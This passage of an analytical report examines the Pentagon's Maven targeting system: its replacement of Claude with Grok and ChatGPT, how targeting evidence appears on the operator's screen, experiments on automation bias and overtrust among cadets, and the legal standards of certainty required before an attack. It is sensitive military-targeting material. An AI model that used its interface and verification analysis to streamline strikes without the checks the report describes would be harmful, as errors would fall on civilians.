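For most of the time Maven has used a language model, that model was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir brought Claude onto classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. In early 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within six months.

As of December 2026, Maven no longer uses Claude, and the best public evidence suggests that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT have replaced it. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed in October that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. According to Stanley's court statement, Maven includes a government version of Grok, used for targeting among other purposes. The evidence for ChatGPT is a remark by Emil Michael,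 the under secretary for research and engineering, reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that Maven users who had seen ChatGPT's newer versions liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and found Grok much faster than both. Google also has an agreement to put its models on classified networks, one of several described in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), but whether Maven's operators can use Google's models is not public.

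The date Claude left Maven is less certain. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90% of the wider transition was done. In early October several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence. Both statements could be true if the later use was in systems other than Maven. The BBC's sources also describe Claude as part of Maven, but TVN24's summary gives no date from them for its removal.

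Grok's earlier role is also unclear. Stanley said in a statement that it helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. Yet Michael has said that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", and CSIS names Anthropic as the company that had powered Maven's language features. Stanley made the statement to support a motion to dismiss a lawsuit against the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had reason to stress how much the military needs Grok. He gave no detail of what operators did with it.

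Replacing Claude would leave much of the screen unchanged, including the yellow boxes, which separate computer-vision models produce. It could change the summaries, the answers to questions and the proposed courses of action. Two people told Military Times that Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's Claude Code (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). A prompt tuned to one model may work worse with another. An IT contractor complained in the same article that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, which an operator who asks only once would not notice. Any sense operators had developed of when to doubt Claude also lost much of its value with the switch, and they would have to learn the new models' weaknesses during a war.

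### Which evidence reaches the operator

A commander who must decide whether a truck carries rockets needs to know how strong the evidence is, where it came from, how old it is and what speaks against it. The public accounts cover these items very unevenly:

| Item | What the public accounts describe | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Yellow boxes around detections; CSIS mentions no score | Whether a score appears, and whether anyone has calibrated it |
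| Source | Operators can move between sensors on one map | Whether a summary links each statement to the report behind it |
| Date of the information | Live video feeds | Whether older images, map layers and database entries carry a visible date |
| Contrary evidence | Nothing | Whether the software looks for it or displays it |
| Civilian presence | Information on civilian populations, per CSIS; outlines of no-strike zones, per Tom's Hardware | How detailed and recent it is, and whether it appears beside the candidate |
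| Rejected alternatives | Several strike options to compare | Other labels the model considered, and earlier decisions to reject the candidate |

An item marked "unknown" here may still appear on the real screen. A confidence score, for example, would be easy to add, so its absence from a public demonstration proves little. But the accounts give specific criteria for choosing how to strike and almost none for deciding whether the object has been correctly identified. If the working screen has the same imbalance, an operator sees precise figures for fuel and distance next to an identification with no figure, and may take their precision as a sign that the identification is settled too.

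Maven's clearest improvement is in access to sources. An analyst who doubts a label can call up another sensor's view of the same place without leaving the platform. Under the old arrangement, the analyst might have had to fetch a printout from another terminal. The benefit depends on analysts checking the second view and on that feed being independent of the first.

Operators can easily overlook how old the information on the map is. Palantir's documents describe a "live, synchronized view", which means that all users see the same current state of the map, though some of the information on it may be out of date. A drone feed may be seconds old while the entry that identifies the building beneath it is ten years old, and on a clean map the two look equally current. Klare recounts that a preliminary assessment of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found that US intelligence maps did not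 show that the site had been converted to civilian use long before. Live video helps correct such an entry only if someone notices that the two conflict.

Contrary evidence is also hard to see because a map of detections shows only what the models found. An empty patch may mean that a sensor searched it and saw nothing, that no sensor looked, or that the model scored a vehicle just below the cut-off. The difference matters to someone trying to confirm a target. If a rocket unit is supposed to be at a farm and three days of video show only tractors, the absence of launchers is evidence that the unit is not there. Software built to flag objects will not show that evidence unless its designers included a way to display it.

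An outline around a hospital warns operators only about a place that someone has already listed, not about a family that moved into an unlisted warehouse last week. CSIS says that decision-makers need to see civilian populations and that Maven brings this information into the interface, but it gives no example of how the information looks. The layer could show anything from census figures for a district to a recent count of people near the building, and only something close to that recent count would help much with a single strike.

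Manson describes how an Army artillery targeter worked through the marks. He began as a sceptic, came round to the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up. According to GZERO Media, he had little visibility into why the machine had flagged them. This single account doesn't show how common the habit is, but it is better evidence of how operators handle the marks than any demonstration, because he was using the system for his work. It also casts some doubt on CSIS's judgment that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, for which CSIS offers no accuracy figures.

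### How a different display might change the decision

The same evidence can be displayed in several ways. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues from the defence electronics firm Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB present mock-ups covering a submarine, a military camp and reconnaissance in an inhabited area. Mock-ups cannot show how officers would behave, so the arguments below for and against each design rest on reasoning, not trials.

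In the submarine mock-up, software classifies ships seen through a periscope. When its confidence is too low, a warning that the software needs help covers the main screen. A written warning is harder to ignore than a confidence score such as 0.84, and it contains a specific request. The score carries more information but misleads if the model is poorly calibrated.

The warning can also mislead users, who may assume a label is correct when no warning appears. Suppose the warning appears only for confidence scores below 0.6, and 100 ships each score 0.84. If the model is well calibrated, about 16 of those labels are wrong, but none triggers a warning. Showing both the score and the warning would avoid this problem if someone has tested how often labels with a given score are correct in the waters where the submarine operates.

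The second choice concerns explanations. In one mock-up, the software cannot classify a boat as military or civilian. The screen shows a heatmap for each label, with colour marking the parts of the image that made the model more likely to choose that label. The heatmap for "military" highlights a harpoon. The user sees that the boat is a fishing boat and that the model wrongly treated fishing gear as a sign of a warship.

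In the case Anneken and colleagues chose, the explanation exposes the error because the user knows what a harpoon is for. If the heatmap had highlighted a long tube on the deck, the user might have taken it for a weapon too, and the wrong label would have become more convincing. A heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model's label, but not whether that part is good evidence. When software has scored a person from phone records, the operator has no picture to check the score against.

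The mock-up for the camp detects a fast-moving vehicle and a group of people approaching, and the officer can click through to the threat analysis, an explanation and live close-up footage. The footage is new information from another camera, so unlike an explanation of the original score, it can contradict the first detection. But the same screen also recommends countermeasures, so the officer may see a possible response before working out what is approaching.

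In the third mock-up, an assistance system helps the operator through a chat and identifies an eligible target while "implicitly" taking account of the rules of engagement. This is a poor design for a legal check because the operator needs to see which rule the software applied and on what facts. Otherwise, a mistake in either will go unnoticed.

Designers must also decide whether to offer one recommendation or several. Maven ranks several assets, which allows a commander to notice that a slower option is safer. But a list of three ways to attack a truck leaves out the option of not attacking it. A more useful list would include options such as "keep watching" or "send another sensor", along with what each is expected to reveal. It also helps to show alternative labels. An operator who sees "truck 0.52, bus 0.44" has more reason to look again than one who sees only "truck", because the vehicle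 could be a bus full of people.

Finally, the software could hide its label until the analyst has recorded a judgment from the raw image. If the two agree, that is useful evidence, because neither influenced the other. In the earlier worked example, an independent check of this kind raised precision from 22% to about 71%. An analyst who sees "truck" before clicking "accept" adds much less evidence, because the label may have shaped what the analyst saw.

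Unaided judgments take time. At one minute per image, 1,000 detections would take nearly 17 hours, and 5,000 would take about 83. A staff could limit these judgments to detections near homes or protected sites and a random sample of the rest. The sample would give the force a running estimate of how often analysts' judgments differ from the model's outputs, and the force could investigate those differences to find out which was right.

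## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

An operator who reviews a model's output may rely on it more than its reliability warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, such as forwarding a bus that the model labeled a truck. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the software raised no alert.

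Researchers can't detect either bias just from how often people agree with the software. Operators who accept 95% of a model's labels are doing very well if the 5% they reject are the only wrong ones. To detect a bias, researchers have to know what a person thought before seeing the advice, what the advice was, and which of the two was right. They can record all of this in an experiment, because they choose the pictures and the advice, but they rarely can in real targeting.

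### Cadets and civilians at the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test with a military sample. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy's. A guide told them which wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the five easier rounds, a careful participant could still work out the answer from the picture, but in the other five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

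After the first answer, participants usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The text described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

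The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues count this as automation bias, and failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion. The two groups showed algorithm aversion at similar rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not seem to make them more willing to take good advice.

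### What the percentages count

That conclusion is doubtful because the "aversion" figure seems to include people who were right from the start. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the two agreed. The 702 members of the public did five easier rounds each, or 3,510 trials, and about 45% of these had AI advice. That gives roughly 1,580 trials, and the published total is 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519, against a published 516.

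A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. This would also explain why the figure is so high. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, they received correct advice 258 times and kept their first answer 229 of those times. It seems much more likely that most of them already had the right answer than that they refused good advice nine times out of ten.

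Kahn and colleagues give adjusted rates of automation bias of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, about twice the headline rates. The adjusted rates are higher mainly because the regression covers only trials with wrong advice, which divides the same errors by about half as many trials. Before any adjustment, the cadets' 20 errors in 258 such trials give 7.8%, and the public's 143 in 796 give 18.0%. Adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex therefore changes little. The higher rates are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

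Even they understate the danger to a right answer, because someone who has already chosen wrongly cannot be talked into the same mistake. In practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, and half of the advice was wrong, the results would look like this:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
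|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all AI-advised trials (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (published, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| Kept a wrong first answer despite right advice (rough estimate) | 51% | 80% |

On these estimates, cadets were better both at taking good advice and at resisting bad advice. The last row is uncertain because it rests on about 60 cadet trials. If only 65% of the cadets' first answers were right, the cadets' figure in that row would rise from 51% to 68%. The published counts are not enough to establish that the two groups were equally averse, or that aversion was more common than automation bias. A table that separated the trials by whether the first answer was right would settle both points.

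The finding about wrong advice is much firmer, since cadets followed it less than half as often on either published measure. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the difference, but in their regression neither a person's AI background nor their practice score predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may also have paid more attention. All were volunteers from a single course, and they earned a small bonus towards their grade for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right.

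The three-year gap between the samples also matters. Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples remain comparable because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the pictures, but people's trust in something called an "AI algorithm" may well have changed between 2022 and 2025 as chatbots became familiar.

Shooting down the wrong aircraft also had no real consequences, and the median cadet finished in 12 minutes. The advice was wrong half the time, which would be intolerable in a fielded system and could make the results too reassuring. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators who have seen a system get hundreds of labels right have more reason to trust it, and are less likely to be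 checking its labels when it gets one wrong.

Claims about testing affected cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. For the public, the figures were almost the same, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' pattern as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were true, but in the experiment the adviser described as better tested was no more accurate. People who respond to such claims would be easier to mislead if a supplier exaggerated its test results.

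### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 young people came from a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) first described the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They scored each person's AI background based on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it, and compared this score with how often the person changed an answer after AI advice.

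People with the least background switched 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. In their account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners know enough to be impressed by it, and experts also know where it fails.

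Switching is a poor measure of bias, however, because half of the advice was right. A better measure, given in an appendix, counts only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly when practicing, about 50% of these switches were improvements at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest. Knowing more about AI was thus associated with better choices about when to follow the advice, which supports training more strongly than the curve does.

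The expert end of the curve is also based on few people. The average score for AI background was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of more than 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Still, the rise among beginners matters to anyone designing a short course, such as the eight-hour one for Maven operators.

Participants' knowledge of their own ability also mattered. After practice rounds with feedback, those who had got every round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

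### When people cannot look again

People deferred to the machine far more often in two simulated drone-strike experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each. Each image had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

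The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8% of the time. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

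The robot's agreement also raised participants' confidence in their answer, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement was random and contained no information. An operator could likewise become more confident in a wrong target because an uninformative second opinion happened to match.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A humanoid robot in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their answers with a humanoid that talked and reacted, and 65.1% with a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. A military screen without a face or a voice could therefore have a similar effect.

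Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the label fits the definition of automation bias, since random advice warrants no reliance. But participants could not tell that the advice was random. The robot admitted it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants who had been right in earlier rounds. On average, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Changing an uncertain answer to match a partner who seems more capable is reasonable, and people did it mainly when they were unsure. Those who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. The participants' situation is more worrying than their behavior, because targeting staff may also wait a long time to learn whether an identification was right, or never find out.

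Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no such deference in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In August and September 2024, 81 officer cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on reconnaissance. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which someone approached with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of a vision model, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often cadets chose correctly.

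With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still not very reassuring, because the cadets made many errors that an accurate label could have corrected. In the higher-resolution clips of one series, the model estimates imply that cadets chose correctly more than nine times in ten when the person carried a rifle, but only about three times in ten when the person carried a camera. Many cadets must have shot someone holding a camera. If accurate labels did nothing to prevent this, the cadets were ignoring a useful warning.

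Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have discounted the labels because they were told in their briefing that labels could be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also told people it was fallible and they followed it anyway. A more likely explanation is that the Australian cadets could see the person on the video, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. The aircraft experiment falls between the two, since its participants had a picture to examine but little time to examine it.

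The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. But if it is right, operators will defer most to the outputs that are hardest for them to check, such as summaries of reports and scores based on phone records.

### What officers say they trust

Senior officers say they hold AI to stricter standards than any of this behaviour suggests. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulation, and the number of civilians killed.

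On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 at the highest precision tested and 0.59 at the lowest. Trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when they were highest. International regulation raised trust. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems that leave no human to hold accountable.

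These answers suggest that officers don't defer to machines on principle, but they don't show how the same officers would treat a recommendation on a busy night. Lushenko told respondents how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died, whereas an operator may not have a measured error rate and cannot know the death toll beforehand. The survey also asked about a technology in general, so respondents didn't have to accept or reject a specific recommendation.

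West Point cadets have similarly mixed opinions of AI. In the survey by Kahn and colleagues, they were more excited about it than the public was, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly agreed. Such scepticism may fade with daily use, particularly if the system is usually right.

### Moral advice and the sense of responsibility

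Advice can affect both how people identify a target and what they are willing to do once they know the facts. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 62 US military cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a fictional war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with six million deaths in total, to sacrificing all the civilians, with four million.

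The adviser first recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Of the 62 cadets, 30 changed their answer (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The robot was thus about as persuasive as the human, but the human group had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a fair-sized difference. Everyone received advice, so it is also unclear how many would have changed their answers just from being asked again. Wolff's dissertation likewise found that AI and human advice had similar effects on moral choices. In its first study, however, advice to follow a moral rule worked while advice to maximise the overall good had little effect, which is hard to reconcile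 with the cadets' first shift. The content and wording of the advice may matter more than who gives it.

People may also feel less responsible when a machine has advised them, and so take less care. Psychologists study this partly through the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, many studies have found that automation can weaken this sense.

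The closest military evidence comes from *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), in which cadets played drone operators. In separate blocks, they worked without help, with an aggressive AI, or with a conservative one, and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and an attack risked collateral damage. The AIs influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. Cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, but an indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. People may say that they feel less responsible while still experiencing the action as their own.

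Civilian research suggests that people may hand decisions to a machine partly to feel less responsible for them. In the money-sharing experiment *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who brought in an AI gave less to the other person, and those who normally care more about others were the most likely to bring it in. Rahwan (2025), in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, reports that more than 8,000 participants across 13 experiments behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. Participants in both studies let the machine act for them rather than just advise them, and money was at stake, not lives. The findings make it plausible that an officer might welcome a recommendation partly as cover for a hard choice. Nobody has yet shown that feeling less responsible leads to worse target checks.

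### The artillery targeter and the USS Vincennes

Field cases have the stakes that experiments lack, but they rarely come with a known right answer for every decision. For example, the Army targeter's repeated clicks on "accept" fit automation bias, but they would look the same if every mark had been correct. Katrina Manson, who told the story, believes the speed of the process is quietly eroding the ability to verify targets, according to GZERO Media.

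Human review of a machine's recommended targets is useful only if the reviewer would reject a wrong one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right. A reviewer who accepts them all leaves 100 wrong targets on the list, as if nobody had reviewed it. A force could test for this by mixing in a few recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer rejects. It would need a safeguard to stop the planted recommendations from going any further.

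The usual example of the opposite error is the cruiser USS Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

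The official US inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower version. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and associated it with a military code. Aegis tracked the aircraft and displayed its signals, but the crew had to judge what kind of aircraft it was. They misread or misreported correct information during a surface battle, rather than refusing a machine's recommendation.

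The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion but strong evidence that accurate data can fail to inform a decision. A modern system that labeled the aircraft "airliner, climbing" might have helped the captain, or the same expectation of an attack might have led him to discount the label.

The Patriot air defence system produced the opposite failure in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people, caused partly by failures in the system's automated tracking and in its ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Established practice was to default to the automated settings, so the fault lay partly with the organisation, and a more sceptical operator would have had to go against the routine. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about AI, arguing that when staff follow procedure in trusting software more than its accuracy warrants,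 the resulting errors don't come from any individual's bias.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Independent verification has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which says the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and check it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The contrast between Holbrook's memory task and the Australian videos also suggests that independent verification helps, but no experiment has yet compared the errors of targeting staff who had access to the original evidence with those of staff who did not.

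Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice does not reliably keep them from deferring to it. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone-strike experiments answered first, yet Holbrook's participants still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The first answer is useful only if the analyst can't overwrite it. A second analyst who saw neither answer could review the disputed cases, but this too is untested in targeting.

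Holbrook and colleagues suggest other "cognitive forcing" measures, which make people think before they accept an answer. For example, a system could impose a pause before showing its advice, or show it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

The evidence that training helps is promising but indirect. Cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, and people who knew more about AI made better decisions about switching their answers. Neither study assigned people to training at random, so the differences could come from who becomes a cadet or who takes an interest in AI. Beginners also switched more often, which is another reason to test a course before assuming that it helps. A sensible course would give operators practice cases with known answers, including some that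 the model gets wrong, and show them afterwards how often they and the model were right.

General warnings that a machine can be wrong have not worked well. Holbrook's participants followed a robot that had called itself fallible, while the Australian cadets, whose briefing mentioned wrong labels, apparently disregarded correct labels as well. Operators would know when to check more carefully if they had a specific warning, such as a measured error rate for vehicles under trees, but none of these experiments tested one.

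More time may help, but it can't correct an error that the operator also makes. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It might flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from the training data. If the operator also finds the movement suspicious, the mistake is likely to go unnoticed. For this reason, she expects time limits and similar restrictions to be insufficient, and wants safeguards that also cover the assumptions developers build into the software.

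## How sure a commander must be before an attack

Even after a careful review, some doubt usually remains about whether a candidate target is real. The commander then has to decide whether the doubt is small enough to justify an attack. The law of war has a rule for this decision, and the US military has added its own standards, but none of them sets a numerical threshold for certainty.

### The rule of doubt

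Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies a similar rule to homes, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilians. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, notes in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the treaty binds 174 states. The United States is not one of them, but it accepts much of the Protocol as customary law, which binds states because of their general practice.

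Taken literally, the rule would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because no armed force has ever fought that way. They also reviewed the records of the 1974–1977 conference that drafted the Protocol. Australia proposed that the presumption should last until an attacker had established the person's status in some other way. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed ending it once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments and did not define how much doubt was permissible.

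States and courts have since described the required certainty in qualitative terms. Under the British military manual, the rule applies only when there is "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker with the same information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. The ICRC holds that the standard should reflect the certainty an attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

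Lawyers also disagree about what the commander has to be sure of. Schmitt and Schauss think that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, whereas the ICRC includes only members with a continuous combat function. Suppose staff are 95% sure that a man belongs to a group in which 70% of members have that function. The probability that he is a lawful target is 95% on the first view, but about 67% on the ICRC's view if staff know nothing about his role. A model that scores membership, as Lavender reportedly does, does not estimate whether he has a combat function. Timing also matters, because civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection only while they are doing so.

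### The duty to verify

Verification is one of the precautions in attack, which Article 57 of the Protocol requires only as far as "feasible", meaning practicable in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf concludes that a force may skip a check if the military disadvantage of making it outweighs the civilian harm it would prevent. Few rules of war allow this. No state could argue, for example, that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects was too burdensome to obey.

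A check spares more people when the system makes more errors. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about 20% of the people it flags with one that is wrong about 1%. If each flagged 1,000 people, a measure that halved the errors would spare 100 people in the first case and five in the second. The law can therefore require a longer delay for checks when the software is less reliable.

Wolf applies the duty at every stage where an error can occur, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating a particular person. In the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for another building. Being more certain of the intended target's legal status would not have prevented this.

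### The American standards

At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the US military adopted positive identification, which it defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Schmitt and Schauss, who have taught the law of war to US and allied forces, find the term misleading because "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty. They think the law requires a judgment that varies with the situation. Rules of engagement sometimes also use the term for policy requirements stricter than the law.

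A 2013 White House policy set a higher standard for counterterrorism strikes outside the United States and away from active battlefields. It required "near certainty" about the target and near certainty that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. Because this was a policy choice, a later administration could relax it without any change in the law.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual has moved towards the treaty rule. The 2015 edition said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In passages that Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote in Articles of War, the Manual said a presumption would demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. Caroline Krass, then the department's general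 counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* and stressed that the law still allows commanders to act "at the speed of relevance".

The revised Manual requires an honest and genuine belief that the target is a military objective, and it rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". It also says the law sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

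| Standard | Type | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Treaty | No "doubt", of an unspecified amount |
| British manual | National reading of the treaty | No "substantial doubt" |
| Galić judgment | Court's test | A reasonable belief that the target is a combatant |
| Positive identification | US rules of engagement | "Reasonable certainty" |
| 2013 counterterrorism policy | US policy | "Near certainty" about the target and the absence of civilian casualties |
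| 2023 Law of War Manual | US legal guidance | An honest belief, reasonable in the circumstances |

Several military lawyers think the Manual's presumption means little without a standard for overcoming it. Writing in Articles of War, Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, compares it to the presumption of innocence, which would mean almost nothing to a jury that had never heard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. He also points out that a commander's belief can be in "good faith" because it is honest, yet not "reasonable" because the facts don't support it. The Manual leaves it unclear whether a commander who acts on such a belief has broken the law.

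Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, argues in Articles of War that targeting almost always involves some doubt, so a legal adviser would have to tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian without being able to say what overcomes the presumption. He advises practitioners to ignore the word "presumption" and follow the rest of the guidance.

Robert Lawless of West Point is more sympathetic. He writes in Articles of War that the presumption is weak for a squad leader under fire and strong for a staff with time to deliberate over a drone strike. That is sensible as long as the enemy causes the time pressure. If the pressure comes from a commander who wants to get through a long list of machine-generated candidate targets, the presumption should stay strong, because the staff could work more slowly.

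There are reasons not to define reasonable certainty as a number. Commanders seldom have a measured probability, and if the official threshold were, say, 95%, staff would be tempted to treat any score of 95 as permission to attack. But the lack of a threshold is more awkward now that software supplies numbers, because an operator who sees a confidence score of 0.84 cannot look up whether it amounts to reasonable certainty.

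### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The July 2023 edition of the Manual appears to be current, and the Protocol's rules have not changed. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm, but outsiders cannot check whether it changes the standard for identifying targets.

The larger public changes affect the people who would challenge a weak case for an attack. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams meant to limit civilian harm. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, Hegseth also dismantled the civilian-protection mission that the Pentagon adopted in 2022, which called for advisers in the regional commands and a centre to collect strike data. The Pentagon told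 ProPublica that it remains committed to its responsibilities in this area. The standard is still "reasonable certainty", but it depends on people checking whether the evidence meets it, and fewer people now have that job.

### A threshold from expected value

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not as military doctrine, shows what a numerical standard would depend on. Let *M* be the value of striking a real target, including any harm the strike prevents. Let *W* be the harm of striking a wrong target, *C* the expected harm to bystanders, and *p* the probability that the target is real. Holding fire has a value of zero.

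| | Target is real (probability *p*) | Target is wrong (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | *M* − *C* | −*W* − *C* |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

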